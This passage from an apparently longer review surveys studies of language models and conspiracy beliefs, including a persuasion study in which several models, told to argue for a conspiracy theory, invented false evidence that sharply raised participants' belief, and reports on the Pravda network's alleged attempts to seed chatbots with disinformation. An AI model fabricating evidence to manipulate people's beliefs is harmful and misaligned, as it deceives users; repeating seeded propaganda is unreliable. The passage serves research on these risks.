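To measure a general tendency to believe in conspiracies, psychologists use questionnaires whose statements name no particular theory. Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025), in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, gave 126 statements from four such questionnaires to four models: Gemma 3 27B, a version of it without safeguards, Qwen3 32B and Mistral-Small 24B. The models rated each statement from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

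On average, the models moderately agreed that the truth is hidden from the public (3.8) and that there are no coincidences (3.4). They disagreed with claims about UFOs and aliens (2.2), the only group of items about a specific theory. Corso and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models to reject particular theories but pay less attention to the general outlook behind them.

However, many of the general statements are reasonable. One is that many important things happen in the world that the public never hears about, which is true of any large government. The table compares the models with people who answered some of the same items in an earlier study.

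| Statement, in brief | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The public never hears about many important events | 4.10 | 3.9 |
| Politicians usually hide their true motives | 4.05 | 3.9 |
| Secret organisations greatly influence politics | 3.62 | 3.0 |
| Government agencies closely monitor all citizens | 2.56 | 3.0 |
| Seemingly unconnected events often result from secret activities | 2.88 | 3.8 |

The last statement was the only one that the models agreed with clearly more than people did, although the models' average is uncertain by about half a point either way. It is also the statement closest to the reasoning of conspiracy writers.

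Corso and colleagues describe the method as asking a model to predict how a person would respond, so a rating of 3.9 might be a good estimate of public opinion rather than the model's own position.

The study offers better evidence that models associate conspiracy beliefs with certain speakers. When the prompt listed conspiracy beliefs, average agreement with the conspiracy items rose above 4.5, while ratings of unrelated items hardly changed. When the prompt described a person, the models predicted more agreement for Republicans than for Democrats, and for poorer people than for richer people. They also predicted more agreement for older people, which does not match surveys of real people.

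### Seeing a plot in two events

If models tend to treat nothing as a coincidence, they should also infer connections between events in new stories. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, tested this with two ambiguous stories. In one, emails surge before a promotion decision, and in the other, business owners make a visit before prices rise. Nine models and 100 people rated how strongly the events were connected on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain".

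People gave an average of 4.34 and the models 5.37. GPT-5.2 gave 6.24. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the difference from people but did not remove it.

The models responded to evidence. When the promotion decision came before the emails and the price rise came before the visit, GPT-5.2's average rating of the connection fell to 2.55. When records showed that a coworker had influenced the promotion and that the owners had agreed on prices, it rose to 6.98. Without such evidence, GPT-5.2 rated the connection almost as highly as with proof.

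The models may have given higher ratings than the human participants because they more strongly expect a short story to mention an email surge for a reason. Both groups read the same stories, so the expectation alone would not explain the difference. Mai and colleagues asked each model the same thing 100 times, which is more like questioning one person repeatedly than questioning 100 people. The high ratings were still fairly general, with eight of the nine models averaging higher than the human participants.

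In two further tasks, the models judged groups or companies from lists of good and bad facts. One group had 18 good actions and 8 bad ones, and the other had 9 and 4, the same ratio. Asked to choose a teammate, people picked the smaller group 46 percent of the time and the models 15 percent. The models' preference for the larger group is weaker evidence of an illusion, because there are more observations of that group. For someone with no prior opinion of either group, a standard Bayesian estimate puts the chance that the next action is good at 67.9 percent for the larger group and 66.7 percent for the smaller one. A model that consistently acts on such a small difference would nearly always choose the larger group.

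These tasks test a model's tendency to connect events, which it could have learned from detective stories and news analysis as easily as from conspiracy pages. None of the tasks involves a conspiracy theory that the model could have seen in training.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory on request

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it.

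In the second study, the standard version of GPT-4o was about equally persuasive in both directions, raising belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowering it by 12.9 when it argued against. One participant began 49 percent confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99 percent. It fell to 10 percent after a second conversation that corrected the false claims.

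The third study added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief then rose by only 4.6 points when the model argued for the theory, but still fell by 11.0 when it argued against it. The model did not support the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to, and in these it often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate information.

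These results support separation. The accuracy instruction reduced the share of GPT-4o's checkable claims in favour of the theories that were false from 22.8 percent to 5.9 percent, close to the 4.0 percent when it argued against them. If GPT-4o had absorbed the theories as fact, the instruction should have made much less difference. Costello and colleagues used another AI model with web access to check the claims, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the change is large. GPT-4o invented much of the false evidence for the conversation, so the result shows more about whether it can recognise falsehoods than about which doctrines it learned from its training text.

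Even when the model was instructed to be accurate, arguing for a theory raised belief by about 5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The model could mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, as the video about flights from Auckland to Buenos Aires did. A truth probe or fact-checker that examines one statement at a time would miss this because only the conclusion is false.

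The fourth study compared four newer models, all of which were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14.0 points even when instructed to raise it, because it usually argued against the theory.

The study measured whether the four models would follow an instruction to mislead. Developers can train that willingness separately from knowledge, so the results don't show that only GPT-5.2 knows the theories are false. GPT-5.2 also gave the ambiguous stories 6.24 out of 7, so it can refuse to promote a conspiracy theory and still be too quick to see connections between events.

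### The Pravda network

Some false claims reach chatbots because people publish them in bulk. The Pravda network's sites, about 150 in all, spread pro-Russian news stories, mostly republished from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. Critics call this tactic "LLM grooming".

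The following month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported a test of ten chatbots. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the test used 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33 percent of their answers.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues dispute this account. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure questions designed to get past safeguards, and for counting against the chatbots some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 and collected 416 answers. Only 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim, and Gemini gave about two-thirds of those.

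Thirty-four answers, some of which may be among the 21, cited a Pravda site. Nearly all were responses to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to *data voids*, subjects on which a search finds little reliable information. A chatbot that searches the web on such a subject may find only the false story.

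The two explanations are compatible, because a propagandist can fill a data void. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that chatbots make errors because of both accidental exposure and deliberate attempts to corrupt them. Another reason for caution is that most of the 416 answers came from repeating the same 13 questions.

Two tests from 2026 examined other pro-Russian sources. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a study by the British think tank Demos of 3,000 answers about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under European Union sanctions. About one answer in six supported the claims, another 31 percent used them without mentioning their origin, and 52 percent rebutted them. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with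 little or no mainstream coverage.

| Test | Models or chatbots | What the questions covered | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 10 | 15 false Pravda stories | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 4 | A mix of widely debunked and obscure claims | 5% |
| Demos, 2026 | 5 | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About 17% |
| GDI, 2026 | 2 | Contested subjects with little mainstream coverage | About 70% |

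The tests used different models and counted answers differently, and GDI included contested claims as well as false ones, so the rates do not show that chatbots became more vulnerable between 2025 and 2026. But the highest rate comes from questions chosen for their lack of reliable coverage, as the data-void explanation predicts.

In a data void, as in a doctrine with few contact points, almost nothing contradicts the false account. However, the Pravda stories are mostly separate claims about the news and do not form a coherent false system. The network's sites also copy the same sources, so a search tool that counts pages would overestimate the support for their claims.

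### Search, later training and wording

A chatbot that repeats a Pravda story may never have seen it in pretraining, and if the answer cites a page, the claim probably came from a web search. Slocum and colleagues found that a simulated search could make a model accept a false account it had not trained on. Turning off search would remove this influence, but a correct answer could then mean either that the model had learned the truth or that it had never encountered the story.

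Later training can hide or change what a model learned. The two versions of Gemma tested with the conspiracy questionnaire had the same pretraining, yet the one without safeguards agreed more with the conspiracy items, so the difference must come from what happened after pretraining. GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories is likewise weak evidence of how its pretrained version would continue a page from a conspiracy forum.

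The early TruthfulQA experiments mostly avoided this problem by testing models before chat training, but the wording of the prompt matters more for such models. Lin and colleagues found that different prompts substantially changed how truthful GPT-3 was. No wording is completely neutral, because the model has to infer from the prompt what kind of text it is continuing.

To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers need models that differ only in their pretraining text, as in the experiment with false medical articles. Outside testers cannot make that comparison with Claude or ChatGPT because they cannot see or change the models' training text.
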